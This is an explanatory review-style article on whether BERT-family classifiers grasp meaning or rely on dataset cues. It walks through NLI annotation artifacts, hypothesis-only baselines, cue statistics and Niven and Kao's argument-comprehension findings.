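# Do BERT text classifiers understand meaning or exploit statistical cues in their data?

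## How BERT classifies text and what the question means

BERT, short for "bidirectional encoder representations from transformers", is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It turns a text into lists of numbers instead of writing a reply as a chatbot would. A small extra layer then turns those numbers into a label, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported record results with the model on eleven language tasks.

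Researchers have argued ever since about whether such results show that the classifiers have some grasp of what texts mean or that they exploit cues. A cue is a surface pattern, such as the word "not", that occurs with one label more often than chance. The case for cues grew stronger when Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced BERT's near-human score of 77% on a test of argument comprehension entirely to them.

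### From text to vectors

BERT's vocabulary consists of 30,000 word pieces. It includes common words whole, and BERT splits rarer ones into several pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. Each piece starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version (BERT-base) and 1,024 in the larger (BERT-large). This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the piece itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second text, since some tasks compare two texts.

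At this stage the vector for "bad" doesn't depend on the words around it. BERT-base then passes the vectors through 12 layers, and BERT-large through 24. Each layer updates every piece's vector using a weighted mix of the vectors of all the pieces in the text, to its left and right, with weights computed for that text. By the top layer, "bad" has a different vector in "not bad" than in "very bad". This design allows "not" to change what "bad" contributes, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular classifier makes good use of this.

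The numbers that govern these computations (110 million in BERT-base, 340 million in BERT-large) come from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues took 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random, and trained the model to predict them from their surroundings. If the word to predict is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model gets a blank in its place 80% of the time, a random word ("my dog is apple") 10% of the time, and the unchanged sentence 10% of the time. Since the input doesn't reveal which words the model will have to predict, the model has to keep a usable vector for every piece. It was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document. Neither task used human labels, and whatever BERT has learned about meaning at this point is a by-product of these two kinds of prediction.

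### From vectors to a label

BERT puts an extra marker, CLS (for "classification"), in front of every text. It stands for no word, but it has a vector like any other piece, and every layer mixes the other vectors into it. The top-layer CLS vector, $C$, serves as the summary of the text. To build a classifier with $K$ labels, Devlin and colleagues added a table of weights $W$ with one row per label. Multiplying $C$ by each row gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

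$$z = CW^{\top}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose $C$ had three numbers instead of 768, and for some film review they were (1, 2, −1). Let the row for "positive" be (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and the row for "negative" be (0.5, 0, 0). The scores are 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, the probability of "positive" is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82, and that of "negative" is about 0.18, so the classifier outputs "positive".

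For two labels and BERT-base, $W$ adds only 1,536 new numbers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task, sets these and also adjusts all the others. It needs a measure of error. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label: 0.20 in the example if the review really was positive, 1.70 if it was negative. Training then searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error over the $N$ training examples as small as possible. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write this as

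$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $\ell$ the error.

This formula does not include the reason a text has its label. If half the reviews in a training set are positive, a classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 50% has an average error of 0.69. The word "popcorn" might also occur in half the reviews, with 80% of the reviews that contain it being positive and 80% of the others negative. A classifier that responds only to "popcorn" can then lower its average error to 0.50 and label 80% of the reviews correctly. Fine-tuning reinforces that improvement just as it would reinforce one that came from following the reviewer's argument. The improvement also raises the classifier's score on a test set from the same source, because "popcorn" goes with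 praise there too.

### The BERT family in 2026

Three descendants of BERT come up often in research on this question. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design, dropped the task about consecutive passages, and trained for longer on 160GB of text instead of 16GB. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, halved the number of layers and trained the smaller model to reproduce BERT's output probabilities. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT-base's benchmark score and ran 60% faster. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, introduced ModernBERT, a recent overhaul trained on 2 trillion word pieces. It accepts texts of up to 8,192 pieces, compared with BERT's 512.

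BERT-type models are still widely used to sort and search text. Warner and colleagues list semantic search, classification, catching toxic prompts before a chatbot answers them, and routing queries to the right system among their uses. They were surprised to find that many of these pipelines still ran on older models, often the original BERT. Low energy use is a large part of the appeal. *TabiBERT* (2025) cites measurements of 0.002 kilowatt-hours per thousand queries for task-specific text classification, against 0.047 for text generation. Quality is another reason to use them. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison of BERT-type models and text generators with matching shapes and training data, in which the BERT-type models did better on classification and retrieval.

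A newcomer can turn such a model into a working classifier with a few thousand labelled examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reason as "the model already understands language". That may be true, but the small number of examples is poor evidence for it, because a few thousand reviews are also enough for a model to learn to rely on the word "popcorn" as a cue.

### Natural language inference

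Much of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). The classifier gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed their crowdworkers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with these hypotheses:

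| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific does not contradict a report that a boat sank in the Atlantic if there were two boats. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by using photo captions as premises, and collected about 570,000 pairs, known as SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, added 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing, known as MultiNLI. Some of these are hard to label. The majority of annotators labeled "I am a lacto-vegetarian" as neutral to the claim that the speaker likes cheese too much to give up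 dairy, but one said it entailed the claim.

Williams and colleagues defended NLI as a test of understanding by arguing that the only hard part is extracting the meanings of the two sentences, which involves handling quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity. In principle, BERT is well equipped for this task. It takes in both sentences as one sequence with a separator between them, so the vectors of the hypothesis can draw on those of the premise at every layer. BERT-large labelled 86.7% of the MultiNLI test pairs correctly, while individual annotators agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time. BERT was therefore about as good as a crowdworker at extracting meaning, provided that, as the defence assumes, there is no easier way to arrive at the label.

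### Cues, encoded information and reliance

"BERT exploits cues" and "BERT understands meaning" each tend to bundle together claims that need different evidence.

A cue is a pattern in the data, so counting can show whether it exists without any model. Ravuru and Srivastava report that in MultiNLI the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are. A cue is spurious if it predicts the label because of how people made the dataset rather than because of what the task requires.

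A classifier doesn't necessarily use a cue that is present in its data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for this by rewriting examples to remove a pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, then measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six, although both were trained on MultiNLI. They confirmed none for sentiment classifiers. A spurious cue that a trained classifier relies on is called a shortcut, and evidence for one has to come from the classifier's behaviour or internal workings.

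A model's vectors can also hold information about meaning that the model doesn't need for its task. Researchers look for such information by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the vectors as input and predicts some property of the text, such as the tense of the main verb. If the probe does well, the vectors contain that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether the model needs it. They trained NLI models on a part of MultiNLI in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered tense from one model's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the training data was the same size but tense varied, accuracy was 82.9%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors and remained after training.

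Those models were older and simpler than BERT, but the lesson should still apply, since BERT brings far more from pretraining into any task than they did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, repeats the warning for current work that a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

The question is whether a classifier relies on meaning or cues to choose a label, and neither rich vectors nor a dataset full of cues is enough to answer it. The answer may also vary from one sentence pair to the next, even for the same classifier. Each label score is a sum over many numbers, so a cue such as the word "never" and the actual relation between the two sentences can both contribute to it, and either may decide the label.

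### A working test of understanding

Linguists and philosophers dispute whether a system that has learned from text alone can grasp meaning. A more modest test is enough for comparing classifiers. The output should change when the meaning changes in a way that affects the label, and it should stay the same when only the wording changes. Both conditions are necessary, because a classifier that calls every review positive meets only the second, and one that changes its output after every edit meets only the first.

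In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a toolkit for testing language models. Its invariance tests make edits that shouldn't change the label, and its directional tests make edits that should move the prediction in a known direction. Other tests use simple sentences with known answers. They tested a BERT sentiment classifier that scored 92.7% on the standard benchmark. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed its prediction in 7.6% of cases. It failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa failed on only 7.2% of those, so this particular weakness isn't inherent to BERT's design.

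Their results on duplicate questions cast more doubt on whether either model understands meaning. BERT scored 91.1% on the usual test data for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same thing, but BERT got 65.8% of such pairs wrong. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" mean different things, and BERT got 97.4% of those pairs wrong. RoBERTa's error rates were even higher, at 98.6% and 100%. These sentences come from templates and may be unlike anything in the training data, but a classifier that tracked who does what to whom would not fail on both kinds of pair.

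Rewording alone can also change a model's answer on more ordinary text. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, took NLI pairs that RoBERTa and five related models had labelled correctly and generated five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept only paraphrases for which the same model predicted entailment in both directions between the paraphrase and the original. At least one of the five changed the model's answer for 12.9% of the MultiNLI pairs and 23.7% of pairs from other datasets.

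One flip in five is a strict standard, and by the same figures about seven in eight of the correct MultiNLI answers stayed the same under every paraphrase. This stability is harder to interpret than the failures, because a paraphrase that keeps the word "never" keeps the cue along with the meaning, and a classifier that relied on the cue would be stable too. To show which one a classifier relies on, an edit has to remove the cue and keep the meaning, or change the meaning and keep the cue.

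## How cues that give away the label enter a dataset

Many of the spurious cues in NLI data come from the people who wrote the sentences. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 crowdworkers. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses, with the original caption as the premise. This method keeps the labels balanced, since every premise gets one hypothesis per label. But workers know the label before they start writing, so anything they do differently for different labels ends up in the text.

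### The habits of crowdworkers

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for such differences. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and its three hypotheses show three common habits:

| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the description vaguer |
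| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negate something |

Workers found sensible ways to do the job quickly. To write something that must be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write something that might be true, they added details that the premise left open, often with words like "tall", "sad" or "favorite". To write a contradiction, they used negation or an incompatible activity. "Sleeping" contradicts almost anything a person in a photo might be doing, and "cat" is common in contradictions probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

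Some of this may have come from the instructions, whose example about the two dogs used "animals outdoors" for entailment and "to catch a stick" for neutral. In SNLI, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses.

Some of the resulting cues are very strong. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every SNLI hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is a contradiction. A worker who sees a caption about a boy in a large pool can simply write "Nobody is in a pool" as a contradiction. The task doesn't require negation to signal contradiction, since "The man is not asleep" follows from "The man is awake". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced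 data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. The word "not" is also the main cue in the argument dataset on which Niven and Kao tested BERT.

### Guessing the label without the premise

A label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to predict it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore ran a partial-input test, which means training and testing a classifier without part of the input that the task should require. They gave only the hypotheses to fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and word pairs. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, and 53.9% and 52.3% of MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%.

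They describe this as two thirds of SNLI being correctly classifiable from such cues, which is a little too strong, because random guessing already gets a third of the answers right. If fastText had classified some hypotheses correctly from cues and guessed at random on the rest, it would have needed usable cues in about half of them to reach 67%. For MultiNLI, the same calculation gives a bit under a third. Those shares are still very large for a task that should be impossible.

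Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets at about the same time. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where crowdworkers had written the hypotheses to order. The problem also appeared in a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from existing linguistic annotations. The model scored 86.6% on it, while the best published result was 80.6%.

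Poliak and colleagues also point out that a model could legitimately get some answers right without the premise by using knowledge about the world. For example, the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", from a science dataset, is true whatever the premise is. This is a weak justification for success on SNLI, because its hypotheses mostly describe particular photos.

### Measuring how well a word predicts a label

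To find out which words gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. Suppose that a word occurs in 500 hypotheses, 300 of which are contradictions, and that a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. The word then occurs with contradiction 1.8 times as often as it would by chance (0.6 divided by one third), and its PMI is the natural logarithm of 1.8, about 0.59.

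A word that occurs in only five hypotheses, three of them contradictions, gets the same PMI as a word with counts of 300, 100 and 100, although the rare word's uneven split could easily be luck. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The common word's counts become 400, 200 and 200, and its PMI falls to about 0.41. The rare word's counts go from 3, 1 and 1 to 103, 101 and 101, and its PMI falls almost to zero.

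Even the top words on these lists are fairly rare. The five words that most strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. FastText's 67% must therefore come from many cues, each helping with a few examples. Some of these cues are phrases. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that 85.2% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. A classifier that used only phrases of up to three words that indicate a label scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single words that do so.

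The length of a hypothesis can also give away its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Adding a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer, and one quick way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

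### Easy and Hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "Easy" examples, which the premise-blind classifier had labelled correctly, and "Hard" ones, which it had not. They tested three leading models from just before BERT, all of which saw both sentences. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap was wider on the main MultiNLI test set, where it scored 87.6% on the Easy part and 64.1% on the Hard part.

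In tests by Liu and colleagues, BERT scored 90.5% on SNLI overall and 80.3% on the same Hard examples. The premise-blind classifier gets every Hard example wrong by construction, so BERT can't be using cues the way that classifier does when it gets them right. It is most likely using the premise. The ten-point drop fits the idea that cues help BERT on the Easy examples, but it doesn't prove it, because Hard examples might also be more ambiguous or contain more labelling mistakes.

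Gururangan and colleagues warn that trying to remove cues by deleting the Easy examples from the training data can create new ones. Suppose "no" occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 800 are contradictions, 100 are neutral and 100 are entailed. Deleting the 800 contradictions as too easy leaves 200 hypotheses with "no", none of which is a contradiction, so a model can use the word to rule out that label. Deletion also removes examples that a model ought to learn from, such as those showing that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels instead, which is harder because there are so many cues.

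### Competency problems

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set the strictest possible standard for how balanced a dataset should be. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With three labels, each should have a probability of one third given any word. They argue that tests of language understanding should meet this condition, since a competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

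They also model how human bias breaks the condition. Imagine someone who draws film reviews from a perfectly balanced supply, in which half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever a negative review with "amazing" comes up, the person discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. All of the positive reviews survive, but only a fraction $1 - r$ of the negative ones, so the positive share becomes

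$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, two thirds of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Collecting more reviews the same way doesn't help, because the share settles at two thirds, not one half. More annotators would help if their biases differed and cancelled out, but they wouldn't remove shared biases, such as those from reading the same instructions. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome is similar to discarding examples like this, not that people actually write datasets that way.

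Their test for such a bias is a z-statistic, which measures how far a word's share of a label is from the balanced share, relative to what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of the label among those occurrences, and $p_0$ is the balanced share. For the word that occurs in 500 hypotheses, 300 of them contradictions,

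$$z = \frac{0.600 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 500}} \approx \frac{0.267}{0.0211} \approx 12.6$$

For the word with three contradictions out of five, $z$ is only about 1.3. SNLI has some 28,000 different words, and a few would look skewed by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a $z$ of about 5. The common word is far above this threshold and the rare one is far below it, so there is no need to add an arbitrary 100 to the counts.

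The test flags many more words than PMI does because it detects mild biases in very common words. A word that occurs 50,000 times crosses the threshold if 34.4% of its occurrences are in contradictions. The two words with the highest $z$ for neutral are "for" and "to", which fits the habit of adding a purpose.

To see whether such words affect trained models, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and ALBERT may treat the same words differently in a full sentence. The top 50 probably also include strong cues like "nobody", so the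 result is weaker evidence about mild cues.

### When a correlated word is harmless

Gardner and colleagues call all such correlations spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups very different cases together. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive labels. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the label as it was, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. A classifier that relies on "pizza" is therefore likely to fail on new data, whereas it is reasonable to give some weight to "amazing".

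A word that is balanced across the labels can matter just as much. Suppose four reviews are equally common: "was great" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't great", which are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so every $z$ is zero, yet replacing any word with its opposite flips the label. If people write "was great" slightly more often than "wasn't disappointing", some of these words become cues, even if nobody made a mistake in creating the dataset. Such exact balance almost never occurs in real text, and Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will be correlated with some label. Deciding which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that in language tasks the label often really depends on the correlated word.

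Eisenstein seems right that the z-statistic finds cues but someone still has to work out which are spurious. That isn't difficult for "nobody" in SNLI, because there is a record of how the workers came to write it.

### Three causal routes

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a spurious cue can arise, and habits like these are one of them. The paper describes this as the label generating the cue. For example, a worker writes "nobody" because the task is to write a contradiction. The researchers imitated this by inserting an extra token before words like "the" and "of" in reviews, news articles and film plots. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one training set and 90% in another.

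A cue and the label can also share a cause. A big budget might put a famous actor in a film and also make reviewers like it more. The actor's name would then tend to appear in positive reviews, even though neither causes the other. Grunenwald and colleagues simulated this with a hidden coin flip that influenced the label and also determined, with a small error rate, which token they inserted.

Selection, by contrast, creates a cue without changing any text or label. It happens when an example's chance of getting into the dataset depends on both its text and its label, as when someone throws away negative reviews containing "amazing" or a researcher deletes every contradiction containing "no". Researchers have simulated selection by dropping examples until 70% or 90% of those left fitted the cue. Reading the examples one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, since each has a correct label.

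How a cue entered the dataset affects when it stops predicting the label. A writers' habit can disappear when different people write the texts, a common cause can change when the texts come from a different source, and a selection effect disappears when the classifier is used on unfiltered text. In all three cases, a simple classifier on top of DistilBERT learned the cue, and its accuracy fell whenever Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the cue in the test data.

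### Datasets written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write their examples, which is cheaper than paying crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether this gets rid of the cues. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of the SNLI training premises, then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone:

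| Who wrote the hypotheses | Accuracy of hypothesis-only BERT |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The cues were much stronger in the model-written data because GPT-4 repeated itself. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. Many of the words that gave away the label, such as "There" for entailment, came straight from the example in the instructions. A crowd of 2,500 people has more varied habits than a single model given one prompt. Poor labelling doesn't explain the difference, because when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

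The cues in hypotheses written by language models also resemble those in hypotheses written by people. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak found that a simple classifier using only ten words could correctly label over 60% of each model's hypotheses. With ten words from SNLI, the same kind of classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They tried only one prompt and did not filter the hypotheses, so these figures describe careless use of models that are now old.

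Using a newer model and a more careful procedure reduces these cues but does not eliminate them. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture. After a pilot in which words such as "might" and "likely" gave away the neutral hypotheses, they banned these words and contradictions made by simple negation, and required the three hypotheses for each premise to differ in length by at most four words. They also discarded every example that either a word-counting classifier or a strong NLI model answered correctly, and had GPT-5.2 write replacements. Only 2.07% of the examples passed this filter in the first round. This low rate makes cues seem more common than they were, because the NLI model saw both sentences and could have answered many of the examples by understanding them.

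Afterwards, two large language models that saw only the hypotheses did worse than chance. This is encouraging, but the researchers had only prompted these models, not trained them on the dataset, so the test could have missed cues that a fine-tuned classifier would learn. A simpler check did find a cue in the length of the hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses tend to be the longest in this dataset, whereas in SNLI they tend to be the shortest. A rule that guessed labels from length alone had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 51.0% on the unfiltered data, 39.0% on the examples that passed the filter at the first attempt, and 54.0% on the rewritten ones, which make up the "hard" part of the dataset. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to the filtering leaving too many entailments in the hard part.

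## Niven and Kao's test of BERT on arguments

Niven and Kao tested whether BERT could find the assumption an argument leaves unstated, a task that looks harder than NLI. Argument theorists call this assumption the warrant. If someone says you should take an umbrella because it is raining, the warrant is that getting wet is bad. People usually leave warrants out because listeners can supply them, so a system that follows arguments must be able to supply them too.

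Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, turned this into a multiple-choice test. Each item contains a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. The correct warrant lets the reason support the claim, while the alternative warrant would make the same reason support the opposite claim. Guessing scores 50%. This is one of the test items:

| Part | Text |
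|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Alternative warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google |

If every other search engine led back to Google, people couldn't avoid Google by choosing a different one, and Google would look like a harmful monopoly after all. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, the researcher Benjamin Heinzerling points out that "redirect to" is a strange way of saying that a search engine shows Google's results. Even with better wording, solving the item would require knowing that Google is a search engine and that monopolies harm people by taking away their choices, and the item provides neither fact.

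### How crowdworkers wrote the warrants

The arguments come from 5,000 reader comments that Habernal and colleagues took from 188 debates on the *New York Times* website, each about a yes-or-no question. Crowdworkers recorded which side each comment took, marked its reasons and summarised each one. The researchers kept the 1,955 reason-claim pairs for which workers agreed that the reason favoured the claim over its opposite.

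Warrants were harder to collect. When earlier researchers asked annotators to write down missing assumptions, the answers varied widely, so Habernal and colleagues had workers start from the opposite claim. One commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because they need their claws "for defense and instinct". Workers had to explain how this reason could support keeping declawing legal, for example because "most house cats don't face enemies". This explanation became the alternative warrant. Workers then changed it as little as possible to make it support the original claim, which produced the correct warrant, "most house cats face enemies".

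Other workers checked the results. They saw an alternative warrant with the claim it was meant to support and had to tell the real reason from a decoy. They also rated how logical the alternative was, and finally checked that only one of the two warrants fitted the argument. Of 5,342 alternative warrants, 1,970 were used in finished items. The 1,210 items from debates between 2011 and 2015 became the training set, the 316 from 2016 the validation set, and the 444 from 2017 the test set.

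Since the two warrants use nearly the same words, a system can't find the right one by looking for words that fit the topic. But the easiest small change to a sentence is to add or remove a "not". The negation is in the wrong warrant in the cat example, but it is more often in the correct one, because workers tended to write a plain assertion for the alternative and then negate it to get the correct warrant. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues described this pattern in *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) after running a competition on the dataset, a year before BERT's result.

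Of the 21 systems that had entered, the winner scored 71.2%, the runner-up 60.6%, and only the top three did significantly better than guessing. The correct warrant contained a negation in the 32 test items that every system solved, and the wrong warrant contained it in the 13 that none solved. One of the 13 has the same claim and reason as the Google item above. Its correct warrant is that people "can opt-out from being indexed by their search engine", and its wrong warrant is that they "cannot".

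### A score close to that of people

Habernal and colleagues measured human performance by giving 173 participants ten questions each from a sample of 100 test items. The average score was 79.8%. Education and familiarity with the topic made little difference, but participants with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%.

BERT-large scored 77.0%, which Niven and Kao compare with 79.8% for "untrained" people. That figure is the average for all 173 participants, including the trained ones. People without training presumably scored a little lower, which would put BERT no more than 2.8 points behind them. But 77.0% was the best of 20 runs that differed only in their random seed. The median run scored 71.2%, the same as the competition winner.

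Even the median was surprising, because BERT had only 1,210 training examples and nobody had given it the knowledge about monopolies, cats or Russian foreign policy that the items require. It might have learned some of this in pretraining, but Niven and Kao suspected a simpler explanation.

The way they set up BERT leaves room for one. The classifier never compares the two warrants directly. It reads the reason and claim together with one warrant, and turns the CLS vector into a single score. It then does the same with the other warrant. If $c$ is the claim, $r$ the reason and $w_j$ one of the warrants, then

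$$z_j = m_\theta(c, r, w_j), \qquad (p_0, p_1) = \text{softmax}(z_0, z_1)$$

where $m_\theta$ is BERT with its extra layer. The classifier chooses the warrant with the higher score. This arrangement stops BERT from learning that, say, the second warrant is correct more often. But it can still learn to add something to the score of any warrant that contains "not", whatever the claim and reason are.

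### Measuring what a cue is worth

Niven and Kao define three quantities for a cue $k$, which can be a word or a two-word phrase. A cue can help to choose between two warrants only if it occurs in exactly one of them. The number of items in which it does is its applicability. Let $T_0^{(i)}$ and $T_1^{(i)}$ be the sets of words and phrases in the two warrants of item $i$, let $y_i$ be the number of the correct warrant, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

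$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists j:\ k \in T_j^{(i)} \text{ and } k \notin T_{1-j}^{(i)}\right]$$

The cue's productivity is the share of these items in which the warrant with the cue is the correct one:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[k \in T_{y_i}^{(i)} \text{ and } k \notin T_{1-y_i}^{(i)}\right]$$

Its coverage is the share of all $n$ items to which it applies:

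$$\xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

The two Google items can serve as a small example dataset if "don't" and "cannot" count as containing "not". The cue applies to both items, so its applicability is 2 and its coverage is 1. It points to the correct warrant in one of them, so its productivity is 0.5, and following it would be no better than guessing.

Productivity and coverage together determine how well a classifier would do if it followed a single cue wherever possible and guessed everywhere else:

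$$\text{accuracy} = \xi_k \pi_k + \frac{1 - \xi_k}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \xi_k\left(\pi_k - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The strongest single-word cue that Niven and Kao found was "not". The last column of this table applies the formula to their figures:

| Items | Productivity of "not" | Coverage | Accuracy from following "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
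| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

In the training set, "not" is a strong cue. It applies to about 800 items with a productivity of 0.65, which gives a $z$ of about 8.5 on the statistical test that Gardner and colleagues proposed. A model would almost certainly learn a cue this strong during fine-tuning. In the test set, however, $z$ is only about 0.7, which could easily be chance. Using "not" to choose answers there yields about seven more correct answers than guessing, whereas BERT's best run got about 120 more.

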